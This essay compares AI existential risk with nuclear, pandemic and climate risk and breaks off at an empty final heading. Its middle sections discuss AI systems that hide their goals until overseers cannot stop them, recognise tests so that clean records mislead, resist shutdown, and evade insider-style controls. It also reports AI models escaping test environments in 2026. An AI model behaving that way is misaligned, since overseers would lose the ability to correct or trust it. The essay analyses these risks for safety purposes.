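# Whether AI risk needs a different kind of vigilance from nuclear, pandemic and climate risk

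## The question and the practices being compared

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement about artificial intelligence (AI). Its signatories called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology had also signed, but leaders from Meta had not.

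The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is deliberately short because, as its organisers explain on the page that hosts it, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its one sentence ranks AI risk by importance but leaves open what anyone should do about it, and equally important risks can need different methods. Health agencies watch for unusual clusters of illness, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material to check that no state diverts it to weapons, and neither method would do much against the other danger. So someone who accepts the ranking can still ask whether governments and companies can guard against AI by applying methods they already use elsewhere more strictly, or whether AI undermines something those methods depend on.

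People have long feared that machines could take control. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and then turns to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually "take control". For most of the time since then, people had no such machine to inspect.

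The question concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text, program computers and answer scientific questions. They learn these abilities from data, without a programmer spelling them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says that the models' inner workings remain poorly understood.

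### A test for a difference in kind

For all these risks, vigilance means the ongoing work of preventing, detecting, containing and recovering from a danger, by technical and institutional means. At a nuclear reactor, those means include a back-up cooling pump and a regulator who can shut the reactor down. The work has to continue even in years when nothing happens.

Each of these practices depends on a premise, which often goes unstated because it is so reliable. Comparing AI with an older risk means identifying the premise that makes the older practice work and checking whether it holds for AI. AI differs in kind if the premise is false and more effort cannot restore it, and in degree if the existing practice works for AI once people make it stricter, faster or better funded.

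A metal detector at a courthouse door illustrates the distinction between a difference in degree and a difference in kind. The detector works because weapons contain metal. If visitors start to carry smaller knives, the guards can increase the sensitivity and accept more false alarms from belt buckles. This is a difference in degree, because the same practice still works. If a visitor carries a ceramic knife with no metal in it, the detector cannot find it at any setting, and the guards need another practice, such as searching people by hand. But if a law required manufacturers to embed a strip of steel in every ceramic knife, and they all obeyed, the detector would work again. Ceramic knives would then be a difference in degree too, because effort had made it true again that weapons contain metal.

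The ceramic knife gets past the metal detector, but a hand search would still find it. This test therefore judges each practice separately, and there is no reason to expect the same verdict for every practice that people might borrow for AI. The test also doesn't consider how dangerous the thing is. The detector would still find a bomb in a steel case, even though the bomb could kill everyone in the courthouse.

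The weak point of the test is the word "cannot". Evidence about AI will usually show only that nobody has restored a premise so far, not that nobody could. Establishing a difference in kind requires a reason why effort would fail. For example, a magnetic field has nothing to act on in a ceramic blade. A list of failed attempts is weaker support, particularly in a field this young.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes another yardstick, which he calls governance tractability. If audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm, AI remains governable. If harm grows faster than oversight, AI begins to look like a break with the past. People could measure this, but the result wouldn't show why harm was growing faster than oversight. A premise might have failed, or a regulator might just have too few inspectors.

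### Prevention, response and resilience

Comparing the practices requires a common framework, and *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) provides one. It matches one layer of defence to how a catastrophe starts, one to why people don't stop it, and one to how it reaches everyone. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response keeps a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction.

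In their example, terrorists release an engineered virus. Police work or control over dangerous information might prevent the release. Response includes early detection and measures that slow the spread, and because epidemics grow exponentially, acting early matters far more than acting late. If prevention and response both fail, survival may depend on isolated communities, submarine crews or self-sufficient refuges that the virus has not reached.

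The arithmetic behind the scheme is short. Let *c* be the probability that a peril gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction from that peril is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

With invented figures of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and 5 per cent, *p* comes to one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three halves *p*, but cutting *c* by five percentage points, from 10 to 5 per cent, also halves *p*, while cutting *g* by five points, from 20 to 15 per cent, lowers it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which probability they can halve most often for their money, and that a large enough budget should normally go to all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any single layer run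 out. They allow exceptions for cases such as a large asteroid impact, after which *g* is close to 1 and little can change it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

The table sets out familiar practices in this order. For AI it gives the question that a corresponding practice would have to answer.

| Layer | Nuclear weapons | Reactors | Pandemics | Climate change | Frontier AI |
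|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Inspection of nuclear material; deterrence | Licensing; back-up cooling | Laboratory biosafety | Cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions | Can anyone identify a dangerous model before it does harm? |
| Response | Hotlines to halt escalation | Emergency shutdown; containment; evacuation | Disease surveillance; isolation; vaccines | Flood defences and other adaptation | Can operators notice a failure and stop it before it spreads? |
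| Resilience | Shelters and food stocks | Clean-up; replacement power | Self-sufficient refuges | Food supplies that withstand crop failure | Can people recover if an AI system works against the recovery? |

Some of these cells fit the scheme only loosely. A reactor accident threatens a region, not the species, so resilience in that case means ordinary recovery. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that the boundaries between layers are not crisp. Climate change is an example, because damage has begun while emissions continue. Engineers also use "defence in depth" to mean several protective layers, usually within a single installation, arranged so that one can fail without disaster.

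Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their classification scheme to an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They classify the risk as unseen in origin, because the people who set it off would not know of the harm. It grows by leverage, meaning in a few large steps. They class its last phase as an agency risk, meaning that a deliberate actor is trying to reach everyone and can anticipate the survivors' plans.

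But none of these classes is unique to AI. Nuclear war also grows by leverage, since a few people in a chain of command can start it, and a human group could be the deliberate actor in the last phase. The heads of leading AI companies have since signed a warning about extinction, so "accident", the label for harm that people foresee but don't intend, may now fit AI better than "unseen". The scheme therefore shows where to look for a difference in kind but does not establish one. It also leaves out interactions between the layers, which is a serious gap if one hazard could weaken several of them at once.

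### Four dangers from AI

"AI risk" covers dangers that have little in common besides the technology, and a practice that works against one may be useless against another. For the most severe outcomes, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "catastrophic" to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and "existential" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe.

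Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Chin describes a fairly direct route from a capable model to a biological or chemical attack, in which a human intends the harm and the model makes that person more effective. The measures he lists include checks on customers and protection against theft of the model. These resemble what governments already do about dangerous materials, because the adversary is still a person whom the authorities can identify and perhaps deter.

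In an accident, nobody intends harm, but an AI system fails at something its users wanted. For example, it invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad advice. Industry has long experience with products that fail, but AI agents, which act with limited human oversight, leave people less time to step in before a failure does damage.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. The system may be working very well, but toward the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that, based on evidence that ended in December 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and compromised outside systems.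 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats loss of control as the least familiar of three dangers in a race between states to build highly capable AI, and as crucial for policymakers to recognise.

Slow accumulation of harm has no single moment of disaster. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that research on existential risk concentrates on discrete events that could kill everyone in a short time. They write risk as a product:

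risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard meets that weakness. On this account, AI can do grave damage without attacking anyone. Computational propaganda, frequent automated cyberattacks and unemployment from automation might erode public trust and international cooperation so much that governments handle an unrelated crisis badly. Bengio and colleagues describe a related danger, passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens. The closest older parallel is fossil fuel, which people burned at scale for decades before they understood its effect on the climate.

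The four dangers also make one another worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how competition between developers can weaken safety within a company, which makes misuse more likely, and can undercut the technical research that might prevent a loss of control. AI-powered weapons would make any loss of control deadlier. A regulator who contained misuse perfectly would therefore also reduce the other dangers somewhat, but would have no assurance that the same measures worked against a system pursuing its own goals.

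### Two positions

One view is that AI calls for more of what the world already knows how to do. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, comes close to this view in a 2023 press release, where he says that the world has cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needs "the same level of effort". He asks for effort, and his model is cooperation that governments have managed before. He may well think that some nuclear methods would need replacing, but a press release would not be expected to cover methods of inspection.

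The opposing view is that the older methods would fail however well people carried them out. Makrehchi, who does not hold this view, describes it with citations to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On this view, AI systems might improve themselves beyond human control, and their capabilities might spread so fast that standards, regulation and even international agreements no longer constrain them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, is the organisation closest to this position. In *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. They make no direct claim there about inspections or treaties, but their forecast makes no exception for well-inspected developers, which implies little faith in inspection.

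Makrehchi's own position lies between the two. He thinks that standards, audits and liability can govern most uses of AI, and he reserves capability thresholds, independent audits, staged deployment, kill-switches and international coordination for extreme uses. He also warns that oversight may have to move as fast as software does, and that traditional treaties may be too slow. By the test above, the need for speed suggests a difference in degree, unless institutions could never become fast enough.

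How much someone fears AI does not reliably show whether they think it needs a different kind of vigilance. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked in October 2026 for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the Union's existing AI Act sufficient for rogue AI systems. These people disagree sharply about the size of the danger, but containment standards, incident registries,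 better engineering and regulation by statute all have precedents in older industries.

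## Arguments about a hazard that can reason about its overseers

Inspections and containment standards in older industries mostly deal with hazards that do not react to being watched. A cracked reactor pipe leaks whether or not an inspector is present, so what the inspector sees one day is good evidence about the next. The best-known argument that AI needs a different kind of vigilance is that inspections may not provide such good evidence about a sufficiently capable AI system. Such a system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend, predict how they would react to its behaviour, and behave well until they could no longer stop it.

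### The argument step by step

Nick Bostrom called this possibility a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea builds on two of his more general claims, which Vold and Harris spell out. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, because they help with nearly any final goal. A "goal" here means an outcome that the system's actions tend to bring about, whether or not the system has desires or is conscious.

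The argument then runs as follows:

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and they might be unable to control it.
2. Because intelligence does not determine goals, the system's goals might conflict with human values.
3. Whatever its goals, it would probably achieve more of them by staying in operation and gaining resources, which can put it at odds with people.
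4. As long as its operators can shut it down or change its goals, open conflict would defeat its purposes, so it does better by cooperating.
5. Once it can resist its operators, or take by force what it used to get by cooperating, it no longer has that reason to cooperate.

Steps 1 to 3 condense the argument that Vold and Harris reconstruct. Steps 4 and 5 follow *Treacherous Turn*, the entry on Bostrom's idea at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

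For step 2, Vold and Harris borrow an example from Stuart Russell. Someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine does exactly as instructed by developing a catalyst, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

All five steps concern what is possible or likely. Vold and Harris consider extinction by this route very unlikely, with the risk depending on a future system's goals and how far it can act on the physical world. But they single out the control problem as a kind of existential risk that is new with AI. They spend less time on arms races and AI weapons because other technologies, such as nuclear weapons, raise similar problems.

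Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe a result by Soares and colleagues showing why it is hard to add an off switch to a system that maximises a numerical score. The designers have to give shutdown some value on that score. If the value is too low, the system gains by stopping anyone from pressing the button. If it is too high, the system gains by provoking someone into pressing it. If the designers make the system indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent. The result only covers systems that maximise a score consistently. Burden et al. point out that people do not obviously behave that way, and it is unclear whether a highly intelligent AI would.

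### What a clean record is worth

Tests can mislead even when the system isn't scheming. In an old and possibly apocryphal story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly classified every photograph they had held back for testing, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. All the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. More effort would have fixed this, since testing the network on photographs of tanks in sunshine would have revealed the mistake.

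The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about a failure that would be harder to expose. A 2006 draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008, discusses a proposal to train machines to value signs of human happiness, such as smiles. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a far more capable one might meet the same criterion by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Tests on the weak machine would miss the problem even though it deceived no one, because the goal its makers wanted and the goal it had learned would still lead to the same behaviour.

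Bostrom's version adds deception, and some arithmetic shows how much that matters. Let *d* be the chance that a single test exposes a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, a dangerous system passes *n* of them with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Suppose that a safe system always passes, and that the developer begins by thinking the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. After *n* clean tests, the probability that it is dangerous is

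(1 − *d*)ⁿ ÷ [1 + (1 − *d*)ⁿ].

If *d* is 10 per cent, fifty clean tests lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If *d* is 1 per cent, fifty clean tests lower it only to 38 per cent, but five hundred reduce it to below 1 per cent. If *d* is zero, because the system recognises every test and behaves well in it, the probability stays at 50 per cent however many tests the developer runs.

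So a small *d* is a difference in degree, since the developer can make up for it with more tests. If *d* is zero, more tests of the same sort cannot help, and the developer has to raise *d* itself, perhaps by designing tests that the system cannot tell from real use, or by examining its internal workings instead of its behaviour. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect *d* to fall as systems become more capable, because a system that predicts people well should also be good at recognising when they are testing it, and some current models do recognise some tests. But the argument gives no reason to think that *d* will reach zero, or that developers could not raise it again.

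Bostrom also describes how a good record could make people less careful. While AI systems are weak, the smarter ones tend to be safer because they make fewer mistakes. Regulators and engineers would see this for years and reasonably conclude that capability improves safety. The pattern would reverse only once a system was capable enough to benefit from hiding its goals, and by then they would have strong evidence for trusting it.

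### Adversaries that guards already face

Guards have always dealt with opponents who think. The economist Bryan Caplan made a version of this point in a reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016). He wrote that no creature, group or species is automatically nice, so the possibility that AI might not be nice is a flimsy objection to it. He expected many governments to create hostile AI on purpose, but found this no more frightening than the hostile governments that already exist.

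Existing practices already account for deceit. Security staff at a nuclear site plan for thieves who study the patrols and for employees who know where the cameras are. Many sites have a two-person rule, under which nobody handles sensitive material alone, because even a trusted employee may be lying. Arms inspectors expect concealment with good reason, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned them. Doctors treat bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, which shows that a hazard can overcome a defence without being able to reason.

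| Adversary | Does it have goals? | Does it model the overseer? | Is it inside the perimeter? | How fast does it improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief at a nuclear site | Yes | Yes, from outside | No | Slowly, through planning and practice |
| Insider at a nuclear site | Yes | Yes, from daily experience of the guards | Yes | Slowly, as the person learns the routines |
| State that cheats on a treaty | Yes, though its officials may disagree | Yes, with help from its intelligence services | It owns the perimeter, and inspectors need its permission to enter | Over years |
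| Pathogen that evolves resistance | No | No; the variants that survive treatment multiply | Yes, inside the patient | Sometimes within one course of treatment |
| Misaligned AI | Disputed | Possibly, and better as it becomes more capable | Yes, on the developer's own computers | With each new version, often within months |

A misaligned AI most resembles a human insider. Both would be inside the security perimeter, could know how the safeguards work, and could wait for a chance to act. Developers can therefore borrow much from insider security, such as limiting access, keeping logs that the insider cannot edit, and requiring a second party to approve dangerous actions.

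But insider security relies on facts about people. Investigators know roughly what tempts employees, and most employees fear prison. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that an AI would resemble people in such ways. He thinks human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. The two-person rule also assumes that two employees are unlikely to share a secret purpose. Two copies of an AI model might well share one, so having one copy check the other gives less protection than having a second employee check the first.

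Training adds a difficulty that the insider comparison misses. Burden et al. note that developers might accidentally select systems that only appear to care about the training objective and pursue other goals once in use. When developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, they favour systems that have stopped misbehaving, but also systems that misbehave undetected. Antibiotics similarly kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones. Unlike bacteria, a misaligned AI might also have an insider's foresight, which would let it recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

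Developers also have advantages that no head of security has when overseeing employees. They can copy an AI system, put it in the same situation a thousand times with small changes to see what it would do, read everything it writes and then alter it.

AI remains distinctive in that a system could become better at reasoning than everyone overseeing it. Thieves, insiders and treaty cheats are human, so their overseers can understand a trick once they have found it. As long as AI systems reason at close to a human level, a faster and stricter form of insider security looks workable, and AI differs from the other hazards only in degree. Beyond that level, overseers could no longer count on understanding the tricks they find, as every human security practice has assumed they can.

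It is much less clear whether more effort could restore the premise. Overseers could use other AI systems as assistants, but someone would then have to check the assistants. Governments could also stop developers from building systems that nobody can check, just as the law in the earlier example required manufacturers to put steel in ceramic knives. Bostrom's argument shows how oversight could fail, but it doesn't rule out either remedy.

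### Powerful knowledge as the danger

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that its basic danger is the power it confers. He considers it secondary whether people or runaway machines use that power, and so thinks this whole debate concentrates on the wrong question.

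Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an ASI that obeys its user perfectly to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s and tried to use biological weapons. By Nielsen's account it killed dozens, although its attacks had limited success. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests, but others may undo that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

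Nielsen's worry is a case of what Bostrom (2019) called the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen (2023) quotes the hypothesis in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as the claim that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from breaking the law. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

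Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but Nielsen calculates that the energy in a bomb is cheap. A one-kilotonne explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, or roughly a million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $50,000 at a wholesale electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. He suggests that the bottleneck is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. This material happens to be hard to produce, and nothing guarantees that the next dangerous technology will have a similar bottleneck.

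On both accounts, guarding against AI looks much like guarding against other dangerous technologies, because the adversary is a person who also needs materials and equipment. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests, police can watch groups with apocalyptic aims, and states can agree to control dangerous materials. The vulnerable world hypothesis points to stronger preventive policing and stronger global governance, which would apply equally to a virus designed without AI.

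AI would still strain these practices, because some of them depend on expertise being scarce. If anyone could get expert help from AI, controls could no longer rely on few people knowing how to make a weapon. Controls on a scarce material would still work as long as the weapon needed that material. Nielsen considers reliance on existing institutions the best sceptical reply to his argument, and he cites the ozone treaty and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as successes. He objects that this reply depends on AI improving slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

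Nielsen concludes that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on the values or intentions of the people they serve, may speed up the arrival of dangerous capabilities while lowering the risk of losing control. One alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and Nielsen thinks the product's success helped start a race towards ASI.

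He argues convincingly that control is not enough, since a perfectly obedient system could still help a cult, but this is a less convincing reason to treat loss of control as secondary when choosing safeguards. Misuse and loss of control call for different practices even where the resulting catastrophe would be the same. A developer can close a dangerous user's account and still rely on the model, even to help investigate what the user did. When the model itself is the danger, closing accounts achieves nothing, and the developer can't trust the model's help with the investigation.

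### Whether AI systems have goals

Many sceptics reject the argument because they think it is a mistake to attribute goals to software. Vold and Harris cite the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun among the critics who think the argument relies on anthropomorphism, the projection of human traits onto non-human things.

Yudkowsky himself warns against anthropomorphism. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996), who told people about an imaginary superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold stories about the computer or answered questions about them, they still tended to treat it as though it were human. Yudkowsky concludes that people should assume neither that an AI will be hostile out of resentment or pride nor that it will be kind.

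He proposes to speak of an optimisation process instead of desires, meaning a system that reliably reaches narrow targets among a vast number of possibilities. For example, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. Similarly, an engineer could predict where an AI system's actions were leading without knowing whether it had any inner life.

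This answers the charge of anthropomorphism, but it doesn't establish the treacherous turn. A thermostat has a goal in Yudkowsky's thin sense, since it steers a room towards 20 degrees, but it doesn't represent the people who monitor it. Step 4 requires a system that represents its overseers, predicts what they will do and plans around them. So a sceptic can accept that AI systems have goals in the thin sense and still doubt that they will plan in this way.

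Burden et al. themselves wrote in 2023 that language models lacked intentionality and were only completing text based on their training data. That description no longer fits well, because developers now run such models as agents that carry out long tasks, and some of them got out of test environments in 2026. An agent that keeps working around obstacles behaves as if it had a goal, at least for the length of the task. It may not keep any goal from one task to the next, though, and a plan to behave well for months and then turn against its overseers would seem to require a lasting goal.

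Other sceptics accept that AI could have dangerous goals but doubt that people would build it that way. Ben Garfinkel, as reported by Burden et al., compares AI design with aeroplane design. Most possible combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one open, but aeroplanes fly with all their windows closed because engineers design them that way. Likewise, even if most possible AI systems would seek power, developers could notice the tendency in weaker systems and remove it. Burden et al. reply that a system's ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if AI progresses gradually overall. Developers can correct only the behaviour they notice, so they might fail to remove a tendency that a system hides.

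Eric Drexler has suggested that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. Few systems would then have a broad goal. In reply, Burden et al. cite Richard Ngo, who argues that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts, and Gwern Branwen, who expects goal-directed systems to earn more money, for instance by trading shares. These replies are forecasts about which systems will sell, and regulation could change which ones do.

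Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct two objections that would still apply even if AI systems had goals of their own. One is that any AI catastrophe would require human failings such as recklessness or poor foresight, so governments should work on those failings. They agree that doing so would reduce many risks. But if every bad decision about AI counts as a human failing, they argue, the advice is too vague to use until someone works out which failings matter, and that may require studying the extreme scenarios.

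The other objection is that a dangerous AI would have to get past several checkpoints where people could stop it. They could decline to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives would hold, because it could manipulate people and markets to get what it needed. The treacherous turn is another reason for doubt, even with less capable systems, because operators will not switch off a system that seems to be working well.

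Earlier checkpoints do not depend on catching the system misbehaving. A government can ban AI systems from controlling weapons, and a developer can refuse to connect one to a biological laboratory, regardless of the system's record or whether it has goals.

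## Arguments about failures that allow no second try

Older industries also learn from the failures they don't prevent. In early 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. British investigators recovered wreckage from the Mediterranean. They put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights, until metal fatigue split the fuselage open. As a result, aircraft makers changed how they designed and tested pressurised cabins.

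Regulators have since made this routine. When investigators find a fault, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive ordering every owner of that type of aircraft to correct it. Pilots can also report near misses in confidence, so the industry learns from those too. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, attributes these rules to decades of learning from failures and thinks AI standards could develop in the same way. Nuclear engineers also learned from Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers added neutron absorbers to their other reactors of the same design and made the control rods enter faster.

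Trial and error works because people survive a failure, find its cause, and apply the lesson to machines similar enough that the lesson still applies. One group of arguments for treating AI differently is based on the claim that these conditions will not all hold for the AI failures that matter most.

### The gap between safe tests and dangerous systems

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that existential risks in general allow no second try. People learned to cope with wild animals, epidemics, car crashes and industrial accidents, which left survivors who could adapt. After an existential catastrophe, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Governments would therefore have to foresee new threats and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong.

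Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They separate the time before AI can kill everyone from the time after. In the first period, a developer can observe a failure and correct it. Once a superintelligence can kill everyone, it must never try, because it would succeed. Developers can test safely only in the first period, but what they learn has to remain true in the second.

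The book's online supplement, reproduced in the discussion of *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, uses a co-worker called Bob to illustrate the difficulty. A country is thinking of making Bob its dictator, so it first lets him play dictator in a small town. His good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job. Developers might try to make an AI system believe it had real power. But to know whether the imitation was good enough, they would need a theory of how the system thinks, and they could not safely test that theory in the real situation.

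The argument doesn't require AI to improve suddenly. Even if the change from recoverable to unrecoverable failures is gradual, someone will have to rely on lessons learned while recovery was possible.

### Space probes, reactors and computer security

The book's tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", compares this problem with three fields of engineering. Its "curses" are features that make a project likely to fail.

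Space probes are the closest match, because engineers cannot go and repair one after launch. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) describes how NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander received an update meant to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so NASA could not send a correction and never regained contact. An AI system that resisted retraining would present the same problem, except that the system itself would be blocking the correction.

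The loss of Mars Observer shows the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce those eleven months. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe.

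A nuclear reactor can go out of control quickly once it passes a narrow margin. Each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions, and power holds steady when each generation of fissions causes an equal number in the next. In uranium-235, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, often by several seconds. If each generation exceeds the last by less than that share, growth depends on the late neutrons, and operators have time to respond. Above that margin, power can multiply many times within a second.

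Chernobyl crossed that margin during a safety test. According to a comment in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, at least two people had already calculated, in classified reports, how the reactor could explode under those conditions. Officials considered the technical fix too expensive, so the manuals forbade operators to bring the reactor near that state. The operators needed to watch a figure that the control system didn't display and that a computer in a separate building had to calculate. The accident supports the book's point about margins, but people also neglected a warning, and better management could have prevented that.

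Computer security adds an intelligent opponent. A flaw triggered by one input in a billion is harmless if inputs are random, but an attacker will search for that input. People also find it hard to judge their own defences. *AI safety mindset* criticises people who propose to control AI systems by setting them against each other, because these people seldom work through how the systems might defeat the scheme and instead imagine the systems giving up.

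All three fields nevertheless became safer by trial and error. Programmers patch software after an attack, and in 1997 NASA put another probe into Mars orbit with copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the loss of Mars Observer was final for the mission but not for humanity. The comparisons give good reason for caution because they show how often careful engineers fail at a first attempt, but none of them involved an attempt on which everyone's survival depended.

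A single try can also succeed. Yudkowsky describes how France built the Maginot Line of forts before the Second World War, but Germany invaded through the forested Ardennes, where France had expected to have time to react. Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked.

### How much earlier failures can teach

Several AI safety researchers think the one-try argument gives too little weight to earlier attempts. The discussion of *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error, and Sam Marks, who notes that AI systems may start to deceive before they can do it well. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from earlier systems but doubts that they will learn enough.

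An invented example shows how much developers might have to learn from earlier systems. Suppose a design has 20 independent flaws, any of which would be fatal in a superintelligence, and earlier systems give developers a 95 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they fix all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the chance for each flaw rises to 99 per cent, the chance of fixing all 20 rises to 82 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it reaches 98 per cent. Developers could therefore learn a great deal and still build an unsafe superintelligence. But this is a difference in degree, because learning from earlier systems is more likely to work as developers find more of the flaws. It becomes a difference in kind only if some flaw cannot appear until the system is able to win against humans.

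An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* considers that unlikely. He argues that in reality there would be many generations of Bob. One would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and eventually a Bob might run a town and then a province. For the catastrophe to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. He expects visible failures that grow in size. If people explained them away, disaster could still follow, but humanity would have had many chances to prevent it.

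Others in that discussion reply that developers could fix every visible failure and still miss a hidden one. A model might never form a plan to take over while it has no chance of succeeding, so developers would have nothing to find. This is possible, but it is a narrower claim than the slogan that humanity gets one try, because it depends on a particular kind of flaw staying invisible in every earlier generation of models. Nobody has shown either that such flaws will arise or that they won't.

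### Whether only AI has this problem

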